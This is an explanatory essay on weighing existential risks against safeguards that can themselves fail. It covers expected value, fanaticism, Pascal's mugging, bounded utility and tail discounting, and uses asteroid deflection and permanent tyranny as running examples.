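# Weighing Existential Risks Against Safeguards That Can Themselves Fail

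## The choice between a threat and a risky safeguard

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Any particular one is unlikely, and philosophers, economists and scientists disagree about how much people should give up to make it even less likely. The problem is harder when the means of prevention is itself dangerous. A safeguard is any institution, technology or policy meant to lower the chance of an existential catastrophe. Its failure risk is the chance that it causes one.

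Asteroid deflection is a simple example of this choice. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, the astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994) estimated that impacts big enough to wreck civilization come a few hundred thousand years apart on average, which puts the chance for any one century at about one in a few thousand. A system for pushing asteroids off course could prevent such an impact, but it could also push a harmless asteroid into the Earth. Sagan and Ostro thought a disaster through misuse was probably more likely than a natural one. They advised searching the sky now and developing deflection only after someone finds a threatening object, since the warning would probably come decades ahead.

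Deflection has since moved some way from theory to practice. NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos in 2022, and in March 2026 it reported a tiny but measurable change in the path that Dimorphos and its larger companion follow around the Sun. *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, a reply from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, plays down the worry about misuse. Other safeguards present the same sort of choice, because building them and going without them are both gambles.

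### What counts as an existential catastrophe

In the survey *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Greaves (2023) explains why existential catastrophe can't simply be defined as human extinction. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions. The biological species also doesn't matter for its own sake. If humans evolved into another species, or gave way to beings with the same intelligence and capacity for well-being, nothing important need be lost. Greaves suggests that the best definition based on extinction is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

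Even that version leaves out outcomes that people who study these risks fear about as much. After a nuclear war or a pandemic, a remnant of humanity might live on at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilization. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the planet can support. Or an oppressive regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most people who live afterwards live badly. Greaves therefore defines an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse, whether or not humanity survives it.

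Permanent tyranny is the outcome in which humanity survives under a worldwide oppressive regime that nobody can any longer remove. It is a natural way for a safeguard to fail, because the surveillance and central authority that would help to stop a disaster would also help a tyrant. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarizes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that totalitarian regimes have so far ended in one of two ways. Either foreign powers defeated them, or a new leader relaxed them after the old one had gone, partly because people knew that life was better elsewhere. A worldwide regime would have no foreign enemies, and its subjects would have no other society to compare it with.

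80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on careers, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as saying that a tyranny's length does not decide whether it is an existential catastrophe. It is one if entering it shut off almost all of humanity's potential, so that once it ends, collapse or extinction is much more likely, relative to recovery, than it was before the tyranny began. If it leaves all the chances of success open, it was only a dark age. This makes the label hard to apply while the tyranny lasts. As Greaves points out, someone speaking shortly after a takeover could never be certain that it was permanent. The difficulty is smaller for a decision made in advance, because the chance of permanent tyranny already combines the chance that a takeover happens with the chance that it then lasts.

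### Probability without a track record

Insurers can price the risk of car accidents because so many have happened. There are no past human extinctions to count, and there couldn't be, since nobody would be left to count them. Astronomers can use craters to estimate how often large objects hit the Earth and the Moon, but not how a modern civilization would cope with an impact. There is no similar physical record for estimating the risk that someone would misuse a deflection system.

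People also cannot use mistakes here to do better next time, as engineers do when they study collapsed bridges. After an extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it, and after a permanent tyranny took hold, the people who understood what had gone wrong would lack the power to fix it. The decision therefore has to rest on judgments people make beforehand.

The probabilities in such decisions are therefore degrees of belief, numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how strongly a person expects something, given the evidence. Someone who gives an event a probability of 3% thinks it is about as likely as drawing one of three marked balls from a bag of a hundred. The event need not be random or happen more than once.

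For example, the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth changed as astronomers gathered evidence, although the asteroid's course stayed the same. In early 2025 they could not rule out an impact on 22 December 2032. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) records that the estimate rose to 2.3%, and then on 18 February to 3.1%, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% the next day, to 0.28% after another night of observations, and soon to 0.004% with further data.

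The early rise in the estimated probability wasn't a mistake either. The probability of impact was the share of orbits consistent with astronomers' observations that led to Earth. At first, according to the European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*, a growing percentage of the possible orbits ended in a collision. Later observations then eliminated almost all of those orbits. The agency put the peak at 2.8%, while NASA put it at 3.1%, which suggests that the probability described what each agency's analysts could infer rather than a property of the asteroid.

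The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the Moon. The chance of a lunar impact rose from 0.8% to about 4% and stayed there while the asteroid was too faint to observe. The Webb space telescope observed it again in February 2026, and ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* reports that it will miss by more than 20,000 kilometres. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, finds that neither the Earth nor the Moon is at risk from it for at least a hundred years. The asteroid was never an existential threat, because it is only about 60 metres across and Sagan and Ostro set the threshold for a global catastrophe at roughly 1.5 kilometres.

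It was also an easy case for assigning probabilities, because orbital mechanics determines how much each observation should change the estimate, and two agencies working separately reach similar figures. There is no comparable way to update an estimate of the chance of permanent tyranny, or to settle disagreements about it. Caplan puts the chance of perpetual totalitarianism within the next thousand years at 5%, while 80,000 Hours thinks it is much lower, mainly because most long-lasting regimes would still end eventually.

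### Prospects, value and utility

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, describes each option as a prospect: a list of the possible outcomes with the probability of each. The value of an outcome is a number for how good it is. If a prospect has outcomes with values $v_1, v_2, \ldots, v_n$ and probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n$, its expected value is

$$p_1v_1 + p_2v_2 + \cdots + p_nv_n.$$

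Under the rule of maximizing expected value, a person chooses the option for which this sum is largest. The expected value need not be a possible outcome. A coin toss that pays either 10 dollars or nothing has an expected value of 5 dollars, even though it never pays that amount.

Sagan and Ostro used the same method to compare asteroids with more familiar dangers. They assumed that a global impact catastrophe happens about once in 500,000 years and would kill about 1.5 billion people, an average of 3,000 deaths a year. Smoking was killing about 3 million people a year when they wrote, a thousand times as many. A critic could therefore argue that the money for asteroid defence should go to anti-smoking campaigns instead.

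Sagan and Ostro also gave the counterargument that the end of civilization or of the species is a different kind of disaster, however improbable. One way to make this precise is that the calculation counted the people an impact would kill but put no value on the generations who would then never live. Calculating expected value cannot settle whether those generations matter. Somebody has to decide that first and choose the numbers to match. They added that anyone who accepts the counterargument has to apply it to every other danger of the same class, which for them included the misuse of deflection technology.

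Utility is a number for how much an outcome counts in a decision, and it need not be proportional to the outcome's value. Suppose that one programme is certain to save 100 lives, while another has a 2% chance of saving 10,000 and otherwise saves nobody. If every life has the same value, the expected values are 100 and 200, so the second programme is better by that measure. If utility is instead the square root of the number of lives saved, the expected utilities are 10 and 2 (2% of 100), and the first programme is better. In both calculations, 10,000 lives are worth a hundred times as much as 100 lives, but using the square root limits how far a very large benefit can make up for a very small chance of getting it. Maximizing expected value is the special case in which utility equals value.

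### A running example

To compare different decision rules on the same case, suppose that without a safeguard there is a 97% chance of a good future and a 3% chance of extinction. The safeguard lowers the chance of extinction to 1% but adds a 1% chance of permanent tyranny.

| Outcome | Value | Chance without the safeguard | Chance with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 1 | 97% | 98% |
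| Extinction | 0 | 3% | 1% |
| Permanent tyranny | −*t* | 0% | 1% |

These probabilities are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The 3% is more than a hundred times Sagan and Ostro's estimate of the chance of a catastrophic impact in a century. The value scale follows a standard idea. Greaves equates the value of humanity's future with what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Extinction is then 0, a good future is 1, and anything worse than extinction is below 0. *t* is how far below extinction permanent tyranny is. At *t* = 0 the two are equally bad. At *t* = 1 tyranny is as far below extinction as a good future is above it. This would be true, for instance, of a future just as long and populous as the good one, in which the average life is as bad as the average life in the good future is good.

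The safeguard also causes a loss, *c*, whatever happens. This loss is a share of the good future's value, so *c* = 0.01 means losing one percent of that value.

Without the safeguard the expected value is 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.97. With it, the expected value is 0.98 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 + 0.01 × (−*t*) − *c*, or 0.98 − 0.01*t* − *c*. The safeguard is worth having only if the second figure is larger than the first, which means

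$$c < 0.01(1 - t).$$

If tyranny is as bad as extinction (*t* = 0), the safeguard is worth sacrificing up to 1% of the good future. At *t* = 0.5 it is worth up to 0.5%. At *t* = 1 it is worth nothing, and above that a person who maximizes expected value should turn it down even if it requires no sacrifice. If life under the tyranny were slightly better than extinction, say with a value of 0.1, then *t* would be −0.1 and the safeguard would be worth up to 1.1%.

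Suppose that, of a hundred possible histories, three end in extinction without the safeguard. With it, one ends in extinction and another in tyranny. The safeguard reduces the number of existential catastrophes from three to two, yet for *t* above 1 it does more harm than good. Lowering the overall chance of an existential catastrophe is therefore not enough to justify a safeguard, because the catastrophe it adds can be worse than the ones it removes.

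The choice therefore depends heavily on how bad the tyranny would be, and there is no agreed answer. 80,000 Hours says only that a truly perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction, or possibly worse. A person's wider moral views also affect *t*. Greaves notes that some people doubt that premature extinction would be enormously bad, for example because they care much more about reducing suffering than about adding happiness. The example measures everything else against the gap in value between a good future and extinction. If someone thinks that gap is small, a given amount of misery under tyranny produces a larger *t*, which weakens the case for the safeguard.

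The value lost in using a safeguard may matter less than it seems. If a good future would last a million years at a steady level, one percent of its value is ten thousand years' worth, and few real safeguards would take away nearly that much. For a long future, the choice therefore depends almost entirely on whether *t* is above or below 1.

The calculation assumes that the value of a good future has a limit, and that people should weight each outcome by its probability alone, even if they are especially cautious about the worst outcomes. It also assumes that the probabilities are known and that the safeguard's own danger is fixed. But people often have little idea of the odds, and they can sometimes design a safeguard that is less likely to fail.

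## Expected value when the stakes have no limit

The running example gives the good future a value of 1, however large that future is. People usually measure other projects in something more concrete, such as lives saved, and on that scale the future can be enormous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a well-known estimate in 2013. He assumed that humanity stays on Earth with a population of one billion, and that the planet remains habitable for another billion years. That comes to $10^{18}$ years of human life, or $10^{16}$ lives of a hundred years each. He then asked what it would be worth to lower existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of $10^{-8}$. The expected gain is

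$$10^{-8} \times 10^{16} = 10^{8}$$

lives, or a hundred million. Bostrom thought these assumptions were conservative, because they leave out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, quotes a larger figure from Bostrom's earlier work: the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could hold $10^{23}$ people.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) objects that the reduction in risk only looks small. The calculation counts all $10^{16}$ lives, so the reduction has to apply to the risk of a catastrophe at any time in the next billion years. If the risk is the same in every century, it must be below about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a $10^{-8}$ chance of lasting that long. Many people who make arguments like Bostrom's put the risk for this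 century at 15 to 20%.

The value of reducing this century's risk depends on the risk in later centuries. If the risk stays at 20% per century, humanity gains about five centuries on average, including this one, by surviving this century. At Bostrom's population, that is five billion lives, so cutting this century's risk by $10^{-8}$ is worth about 50 lives. If the risk instead falls to almost nothing after this century, the same cut is worth close to Bostrom's hundred million lives.

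### Fanaticism

Nothing in Bostrom's arithmetic stops at $10^{-8}$. If the probability is a billion times smaller and the future a billion times larger, the expected gain is the same. Fanaticism is the general thesis that any probability, however small, can outweigh a sure thing if the stakes are high enough. Russell defines a positive and a negative form:

- **Positive fanaticism:** for any finite good *x* and any probability *p* above zero, there is some finite good *y* such that a chance *p* of *y* is better than *x* for certain.
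- **Negative fanaticism:** for any finite loss *x* and any probability *p* above zero, there is some finite loss *y* such that *x* for certain is better than a chance *p* of *y*.

If value has no upper or lower limit, anyone who maximizes expected value has to accept both, since there is always a *y* larger than *x*/*p*. Accepting Bostrom's estimate doesn't commit anyone to this, because a person could think a chance of $10^{-8}$ is worth acting on and still refuse to act on a chance of $10^{-30}$, however large the prize.

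The St Petersburg game is an old example of where unlimited value leads. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and if that happens on flip *n*, the game saves $2^n$ lives. It therefore saves two lives with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8, and so on. The expected number of lives is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 4 + \tfrac{1}{8}\times 8 + \cdots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \cdots,$$

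which grows without limit. A person who maximizes expected lives should prefer one play of this game to saving a billion people for certain, although it saves more than a thousand people only about once in 500 plays. Every prize is finite, yet the game comes out as worth more than any prize it can give.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, gets a similar result from a single finite prize. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic the next day to give him extra days of happy life in return. Pascal values the ten livres in the wallet at one happy day. He puts the chance that the mugger has magical powers and will keep any promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion ($10^{16}$). A promise of 10 quadrillion days would make the deal even, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal now expects to gain 100 happy days in exchange for money worth one,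 so he gives up his wallet.

Perhaps Pascal should have heard the promise before he named a probability. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, a bigger promise doesn't help the mugger. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue with a Pascal who puts the chance of actually receiving *x* promised days at $1/(10^6(x + 1000))$, so he never expects more than a millionth of a day. The mugger then announces that $2^x$ colleagues are silently making the same promise, and the expected value has no limit again. Pascal can fix this with a probability that falls even faster, but he admits that his only reason for choosing it is to keep his wallet.

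### The case for fanaticism

Most people find fanaticism very hard to believe. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that this reaction deserves little weight because people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. This weakens an objection to fanaticism, but the reasons to accept it come from other arguments, which don't assume the expected value rule.

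*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. He then offers a hundred years with probability $0.999^2$, then a thousand with probability $0.999^3$, and so on. Each trade looks like a clear improvement because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by a tenth of one percent. But after about 13,800 trades, the chance of getting any extra time is below one in a million. After 50,000 it is below 1 in $10^{21}$, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

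The argument has two premises. One is that a large enough increase in a prize can always make up for a slight drop in its probability. The other is transitivity: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Together they lead from any sure thing to any probability above zero, because a finite number of slight drops is enough to get there. The prize could just as well be lives saved or centuries of civilization. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of these properties:

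- **Reckless:** for any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite prize at that probability is better. This is essentially positive fanaticism.
- **Timid:** however strictly one defines a "slight" drop in probability, there is some prize and some slight drop that no finite increase in the prize can make up for.
- **Non-transitive:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

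Few of the philosophers in this debate want to give up transitivity, so the choice is mostly between recklessness and timidity. Wilkinson admits that timidity may look like the smaller problem. Someone could say that below a certain probability of winning, no prize is large enough to justify the gamble.

However, timidity also has strange results at probabilities that aren't small. Beckstead and Thomas start with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose we change it so that in 99 out of every 100 winning cases it saves 10,000 lives, and in the remaining case it saves 999. That is surely better. Then suppose we change it again, so that it saves 100,000 in the 99 cases and 998 in the remaining one. After a thousand changes like this, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving $10^{1003}$ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may imply that this is no better than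 the original raffle. If so, it must also imply that at least one of the changes is not an improvement, even though each change multiplies the usual prize by ten and saves only one fewer life in a case that is 99 times less likely.

Wilkinson's main argument is about distant events that nobody can affect. Kosonen gives a simpler version in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, illustrated here with small numbers. Suppose that people on Earth can either add one happy life for certain or take a 1% chance of adding 101. Nothing they do affects the number of happy lives on a planet hundreds of light years away. There is a 1% chance that this number is zero, and a 0.99% chance of each number from 1 to 100. The distant planet has no happy lives exactly when the gamble on Earth would succeed. The totals for both planets are then as follows.

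| Total number of happy lives | Chance with the sure thing | Chance with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99% |
| Each number from 2 to 100 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 101 | 0.99% | 1% |

The gamble has a slightly higher chance of the best total and a slightly lower chance of the worst. The columns are otherwise the same. The gamble therefore stochastically dominates the sure thing, meaning it is at least as likely to reach any given total and more likely to reach some. Very few decision theorists deny that a dominating prospect is better. If the distant planet is irrelevant to what people on Earth should do, the gamble must also be better when they ignore the planet.

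The same construction works for any probability. For a gamble with a one in a trillion chance of success, a prize of about a trillion lives is enough, as long as the possible populations of the distant planet go that high. Someone who rejects fanaticism must therefore either give up stochastic dominance or let the choice depend on the distant planet. Wilkinson points out that the unaffected events could be in the past, so a decision about the future could depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt. The person could also end up in the odd position of taking the gamble while unsure about the planet, but knowing that any discovery about it would make them stop preferring the gamble.

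### The case against fanaticism

The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once, so they can't count on their luck averaging out. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on many gambles by different people, some of which will succeed. This reply seems much less convincing for existential risk, because one gamble that ends in extinction prevents any further gambles and destroys most of what the others had won.

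Russell's more technical objection is that the principle about distant events contradicts stochastic dominance once it covers gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose two St Petersburg games, one on Earth and one on the distant planet, have happy lives as prizes and are decided by the same coin flips. Together they give $2 \times 2^n$ lives if the games end on flip $n$. The original game dominates a slightly worse one that has prizes of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on instead of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, at the same probabilities. If distant events are irrelevant, then replacing the worse game with the original is an improvement on either planet, so two originals are better than two of the worse games.

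But Russell can arrange the worse games so that this is false. He adds one extra coin flip. On heads, the game on Earth gives one life and the distant game gives $2 \times 2^n - 1$. On tails, the two payoffs are swapped. Each game alone still has the right probabilities, giving one life half the time, three a quarter of the time, and seven an eighth of the time. But together they always give $2 \times 2^n$ lives, the same as the two original games, so the original pair is no better.

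A defender of fanaticism can restrict the principle about distant events to gambles with finitely many outcomes, or to distant events that are statistically independent of the gamble. Either restriction avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism. But whatever makes the principle attractive in finite cases seems to apply equally to infinite ones, so limiting it to finite cases needs a separate justification. Wilkinson's point about learning has a similar problem. Given stochastic dominance, fanaticism itself conflicts with the rule that nobody should prefer an option if learning the answer to some question would end that preference, whatever the answer was. Russell thinks that plausible general principles count against fanaticism while restricted versions support it, and that all the consistent views are very strange. He doesn't conclude that fanaticism is false.

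Fanatics can also end up paying for nothing. In an example that Kosonen describes, someone holds a ticket for a St Petersburg game with one extra life added to every prize. Once they know the result, they will be able to pay 100 dollars to swap it for a new ticket to the ordinary game. A person who maximizes expected lives will always do this, because any result is finite and the expected value of a new ticket is infinite. Even after winning slightly more than a million lives, they would pay for a ticket that has only about a one-in-a-million chance of doing better. They can predict this, so they pay 50 dollars beforehand to cancel the swap offer. But they could have kept the same ticket for free by turning down both offers.

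Philosophers call this a money pump and often take it as a sign that someone's preferences are irrational. This money pump requires a gamble with infinitely many possible prizes, while the definition of fanaticism involves only finite gambles, so a fanatic can reply that infinite cases cause trouble for many sensible principles. Even so, someone who thinks the future's value has no limit, and who gives some probability to larger and larger futures, may already face something like a St Petersburg game.

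To avoid fanaticism, some philosophers put a ceiling on utility or ignore the most extreme outcomes. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, holds that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks. These alternatives have problems, but Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that fanatics share the most general ones, so there is little reason to abandon the ordinary view.

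### Unlimited stakes on both sides

To apply this to safeguards, let the good future in the running example be worth *V* lives instead of 1, so that permanent tyranny is worth −*tV*. Suppose that the safeguard costs a fixed amount *k*, such as money that could have saved *k* lives now. The loss *c* in the original example was a share of the good future, and here that share is *k*/*V*, which shrinks as *V* grows. The safeguard adds one percentage point to the chance of a good future and one to the chance of tyranny, so a person who maximizes expected value adopts it if

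$$0.01V(1 - t) > k.$$

The table shows the left-hand side, which is the largest cost worth paying, in lives.

| *t* | *V* = $10^{12}$ | *V* = $10^{16}$ (Bostrom's estimate) | *V* = $10^{23}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $10^{9}$ | $10^{13}$ | $10^{20}$ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | $-10^{9}$ | $-10^{13}$ | $-10^{20}$ |

At Bostrom's estimate and *t* = 0.9, the safeguard is worth ten trillion lives, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today. This far outweighs any ordinary drawback. At *t* = 1.1, avoiding the safeguard is worth just as much. A larger *V* makes the numbers bigger in both rows but never changes their sign, so even unlimited stakes don't make the risk of failure negligible.

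None of this requires fanaticism, since 1% isn't a tiny probability. Fanaticism matters when someone argues that a safeguard is worth any fixed loss even if it has only a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction. A critic can answer that avoiding a one in a trillion chance of causing a permanent tyranny is also worth any fixed loss. Each argument works if one considers only one of the two catastrophes, so neither settles whether to adopt the safeguard.

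The formula also assumes that tyranny gets worse in proportion to how much better the good future gets. This is reasonable if both would last equally long and contain equally many people. But suppose that *V* is large because a good future would include settling other galaxies, while the tyranny would stay on Earth. Then *t* shrinks towards zero as *V* grows, and the safeguard looks increasingly worthwhile. If the tyranny could spread just as far, the larger future gives no extra reason to adopt the safeguard. Some harms from a safeguard also grow with the size of the future. A safeguard that made every later life one percent worse would lose almost all of its benefit, even if tyranny were no worse than extinction.

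Pascal's wager has a similar weakness. Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any finite loss from believing in God. The many-gods objection is that a god might instead reward people for not believing, or punish them for believing in the wrong god, and the same reasoning would then favour the opposite choice. The running example would fail in the same way if *V* were infinite. The expected value without the safeguard would be infinite, and the expected value with it would be an infinite gain minus an infinite loss, which is undefined.

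Hiller and Hasan use this idea against the mugger. Someone else in the alley might reward Pascal with just as many happy days for keeping his wallet, and Pascal has no reason to think this less likely. The mugger tricks Pascal by drawing his attention to one remote possibility and away from the matching one. When the two possibilities do match, they cancel out, and Pascal can decide on ordinary grounds.

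But remote possibilities need not cancel out. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub says that buying him a pint will save humanity, because the brewery also develops vaccines and needs two pounds for its electricity bill before a plague arrives. Pascal's descendant puts the chance of the plague at one in a billion, and the chance that the pint makes the difference at one in a million. With $10^{16}$ future lives at stake, the pint saves an expected ten lives. He later objects that someone could tell a similar story about any action, so the stories should balance out. The stranger replies that they need not balance exactly, and that with stakes this high even the smallest difference determines which action is better. Hiller and Hasan accept that their reply works only where the possibilities are symmetrical, although they think some of Balfour's are symmetrical.

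The risk a safeguard reduces and the risk it creates are rarely equal. Sagan and Ostro, for example, judged the misuse of asteroid deflection to be a greater danger than impacts. The many-gods objection therefore shows that people have to compare the two risks, not that the risks cancel. When the stakes are unlimited, that comparison is very sensitive to error. At *t* = 0.9 and *V* = $10^{16}$, the safeguard in the running example is worth ten trillion lives. If its failure risk is 1.1% instead of 1%, and the chance of extinction is still 1%, its harm exceeds its benefit by nine trillion lives.

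## Ways to limit the weight of tiny probabilities

The comparison is this sensitive because expected value multiplies even a very small probability by an enormous value. One way to weaken the effect is to limit how much any outcome can count, however good or bad it is. Another is to ignore probabilities that are small enough. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, traces this idea to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli.

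### A ceiling on utility

Bounded utility is a utility scale with a ceiling and a floor. More value always means more utility, but each addition eventually counts for less and less. Suppose the first billion happy lives are worth 1/2, the second billion 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. Then *x* billion lives have the utility

$$u(x) = 1 - 2^{-x},$$

which gets closer and closer to 1 but never reaches it.

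This deals with the mugger. If there are no other lives yet, saving one life for certain adds about $7 \times 10^{-10}$ to utility. A chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion adds less than $10^{-16}$, however large the prize, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. The St Petersburg game also gets a finite value. Because the person still maximizes expected utility, rather than expected value, they can avoid money pumps.

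At 20 billion lives, utility is less than a millionth short of its maximum. Someone maximizing it would therefore be extremely cautious, refusing any gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything, even if the gamble would otherwise multiply the number of lives by a trillion. If utility falls with miserable lives in the same way that it rises with good ones, the same person would take extreme risks near the minimum. With 20 billion miserable lives, they would accept any increase in that number for a one-in-a-million chance of reducing it to zero.

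Barrett gives an even stranger case. Suppose you are almost certain that the world contains $10^{10}$ happy lives, but there is a $10^{-18}$ chance that you are the only person in it. You can either add $10^{60}$ lives if the world is big, or add one life if it is small. If the value of $10^{10}$ lives is already close enough to the upper bound, bounded utility favours the tiny chance of adding one life.

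Setting the ceiling on utility far above every realistic future leaves Bostrom's argument about existential risk intact, because utility still rises almost in proportion to value across all those futures.

With a lower ceiling, bounded utility can favour a long shot that expected value would not. Tarsney points out that this happens when the future is already likely to be good. Using the function above, suppose there is a 99.9% chance of a future with 100 billion lives, and otherwise humanity goes extinct now. You can save one life for certain, or cut the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. The cut saves only a tenth of a life in expectation, so a person who maximizes expected lives would save the one life. But under bounded utility, saving that life adds almost nothing unless humanity goes extinct, because otherwise the total is already so close to the ceiling. Saving it is therefore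 worth 0.1% of $7 \times 10^{-10}$, or $7 \times 10^{-13}$, which is less than the $10^{-12}$ from cutting the extinction risk.

In the running example, if the good future and the tyranny would both be vast, the good future's utility is close to the ceiling and the tyranny's is close to the floor. Then *t* is the distance from extinction down to the floor, divided by the distance from extinction up to the ceiling. If those distances are equal, *t* is about 1 and the safeguard is worth nothing. Someone who puts the floor half as far from extinction as the ceiling should accept the safeguard. The decision therefore depends on where a person puts the floor, and it's hard to see what could justify one choice over another.

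### Ignoring improbable states and outcomes

A state is one way the world could be, apart from what the person chooses. State discounting means ignoring every state whose probability is below some threshold, and outcome discounting means doing the same with outcomes. Barrett lists several proposed thresholds, which are partly based on risks that everyone neglects in daily life. Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000 in 1777, Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768 in 1785, and Monton more recently suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion.

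The result, however, depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an asteroid hits the Earth next year. If we count each day of impact as a separate state, each has a probability below 0.003%, and at Buffon's threshold we would ignore the whole danger. The same could happen with a safeguard's failure risk. If a world government could turn into a permanent tyranny in 200 different ways, each with a probability of 0.005%, a person could ignore every one of them, although together they add up to a 1% chance. With detailed enough descriptions, every outcome, good or bad, is too improbable to count.

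A more careful rule could ignore only states that are many times less likely than the most likely one, or ignore the least likely states until their combined probability reaches a fixed limit. Such rules never ignore every state at once, but describing a state more finely can still push it into the ignored group. They can also leave someone indifferent between two options even though one is never worse and would be better in an ignored state.

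### Ignoring the best and worst cases

Tail discounting avoids the problem of division by first ordering a prospect's outcomes from worst to best. A person then removes a fixed share of the probability from each end and takes the expected value of the rest. If two prospects tie, the removed parts can break the tie. Dividing the risk of tyranny into 200 routes now makes no difference, because equally bad outcomes are together at the bottom of the list. At Buffon's threshold, the St Petersburg game is worth about 13 lives.

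In the running example, suppose tyranny is worse than extinction (*t* is above zero) and the threshold is 1.5%. The table gives probabilities in percentage points.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from the bottom | Extinction 1.5 | Tyranny 1, extinction 0.5 |
| Removed from the top | Good future 1.5 | Good future 1.5 |
| Remaining | Good future 95.5, extinction 1.5 | Good future 96.5, extinction 0.5 |
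| Expected value of the remainder | 95.5/97 ≈ 0.985 | 96.5/97 − *c* ≈ 0.995 − *c* |

The safeguard is worth having if *c* is below 1/97, or about 1.03%. This limit doesn't depend on *t*, so a tail discounter accepts the safeguard whenever *c* is below it, however bad the tyranny would be. In another version of the rule, the person keeps the extreme outcomes but treats them as no more extreme than the outcome at the edge of the tail. The limit on *c* is then exactly 1%, which is what expected value gives when *t* = 0. Tail discounting here therefore amounts to treating tyranny as no worse than extinction.

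That seems like a serious mistake. If *t* were 100, the expected harm from tyranny would be a hundred times the benefit of the safeguard, and a 1% chance is too likely for this to look like Pascal's mugging. A lower threshold avoids the mistake here, but the result is very sensitive to small changes in the threshold when it is close to the failure risk. At a threshold of 0.9%, a tenth of the probability of tyranny stays in the calculation, so a safeguard that costs nothing is acceptable if *t* is below 10, whereas at 1% it is acceptable for any *t*.

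Small failure risks also add up. Suppose a society considers ten safeguards against ten different threats, each with an independent 1% chance of ending in permanent tyranny. If it judges each safeguard in isolation, it ignores every failure risk and ends up with a nearly 10% chance of tyranny. A tail discounter who tracks the total will notice the problem at the second safeguard, when the combined risk passes the 1.5% threshold. But this means counting the second safeguard's risk after ignoring the first's, although the two are equally dangerous.

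Tail discounting doesn't rule out long shots either. Tarsney observes that if the chance of extinction is 50%, a tail discounter gives a minute reduction in it as much weight as someone who maximizes expected value. The same holds for the 3% risk in the running example, because it is twice the threshold. If the good future contains Bostrom's $10^{16}$ lives, cutting that risk by one in a billion is worth about ten million lives. But if the risk had started at 1%, eliminating it would have counted only as a tiebreaker.

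Tail discounters can also lose money for no reason. Barrett's example uses a 5% threshold and two boxes, Risky and Safe, with a 10% chance that both are "winners".

| | Winners (10%) | Losers (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | Even chance of $1,000,000 or nothing | $20 |
| Safe | $1,000 | $10 |

Removing 5% from each end leaves only the $20 in Risky. Safe keeps part of its chance of $1,000, so it looks better, and the person pays a small fee for it. Then they find out whether the boxes are winners. If they are, Risky has a 50% chance of a million dollars, which is far too large a chance to ignore. If they aren't, Risky gives $20 and Safe gives only $10. Either way, the person pays another fee to swap Safe for Risky, which they could have had for free at the start.

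Thinking ahead doesn't solve this. Suppose the person can either pay for Safe now, or wait for the news and then take either box for free. They know that if they wait, they will choose Risky, which now seems worse to them. So they pay for Safe, even though they could take it for free later.

### Why nobody can refuse every long shot

Bounded utility and tail discounting both rule out some long shots and allow others. Tarsney asks whether a person could consistently refuse all long shots. For some benefit and some small probability, such a person would always prefer getting the benefit for certain to shifting that much probability from one outcome to another, however much better the second outcome is. This condition has to cover small changes to a risk that is already substantial, because real choices usually involve such changes. For example, people deciding whether to work on preventing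 extinction don't think extinction is certain unless they help.
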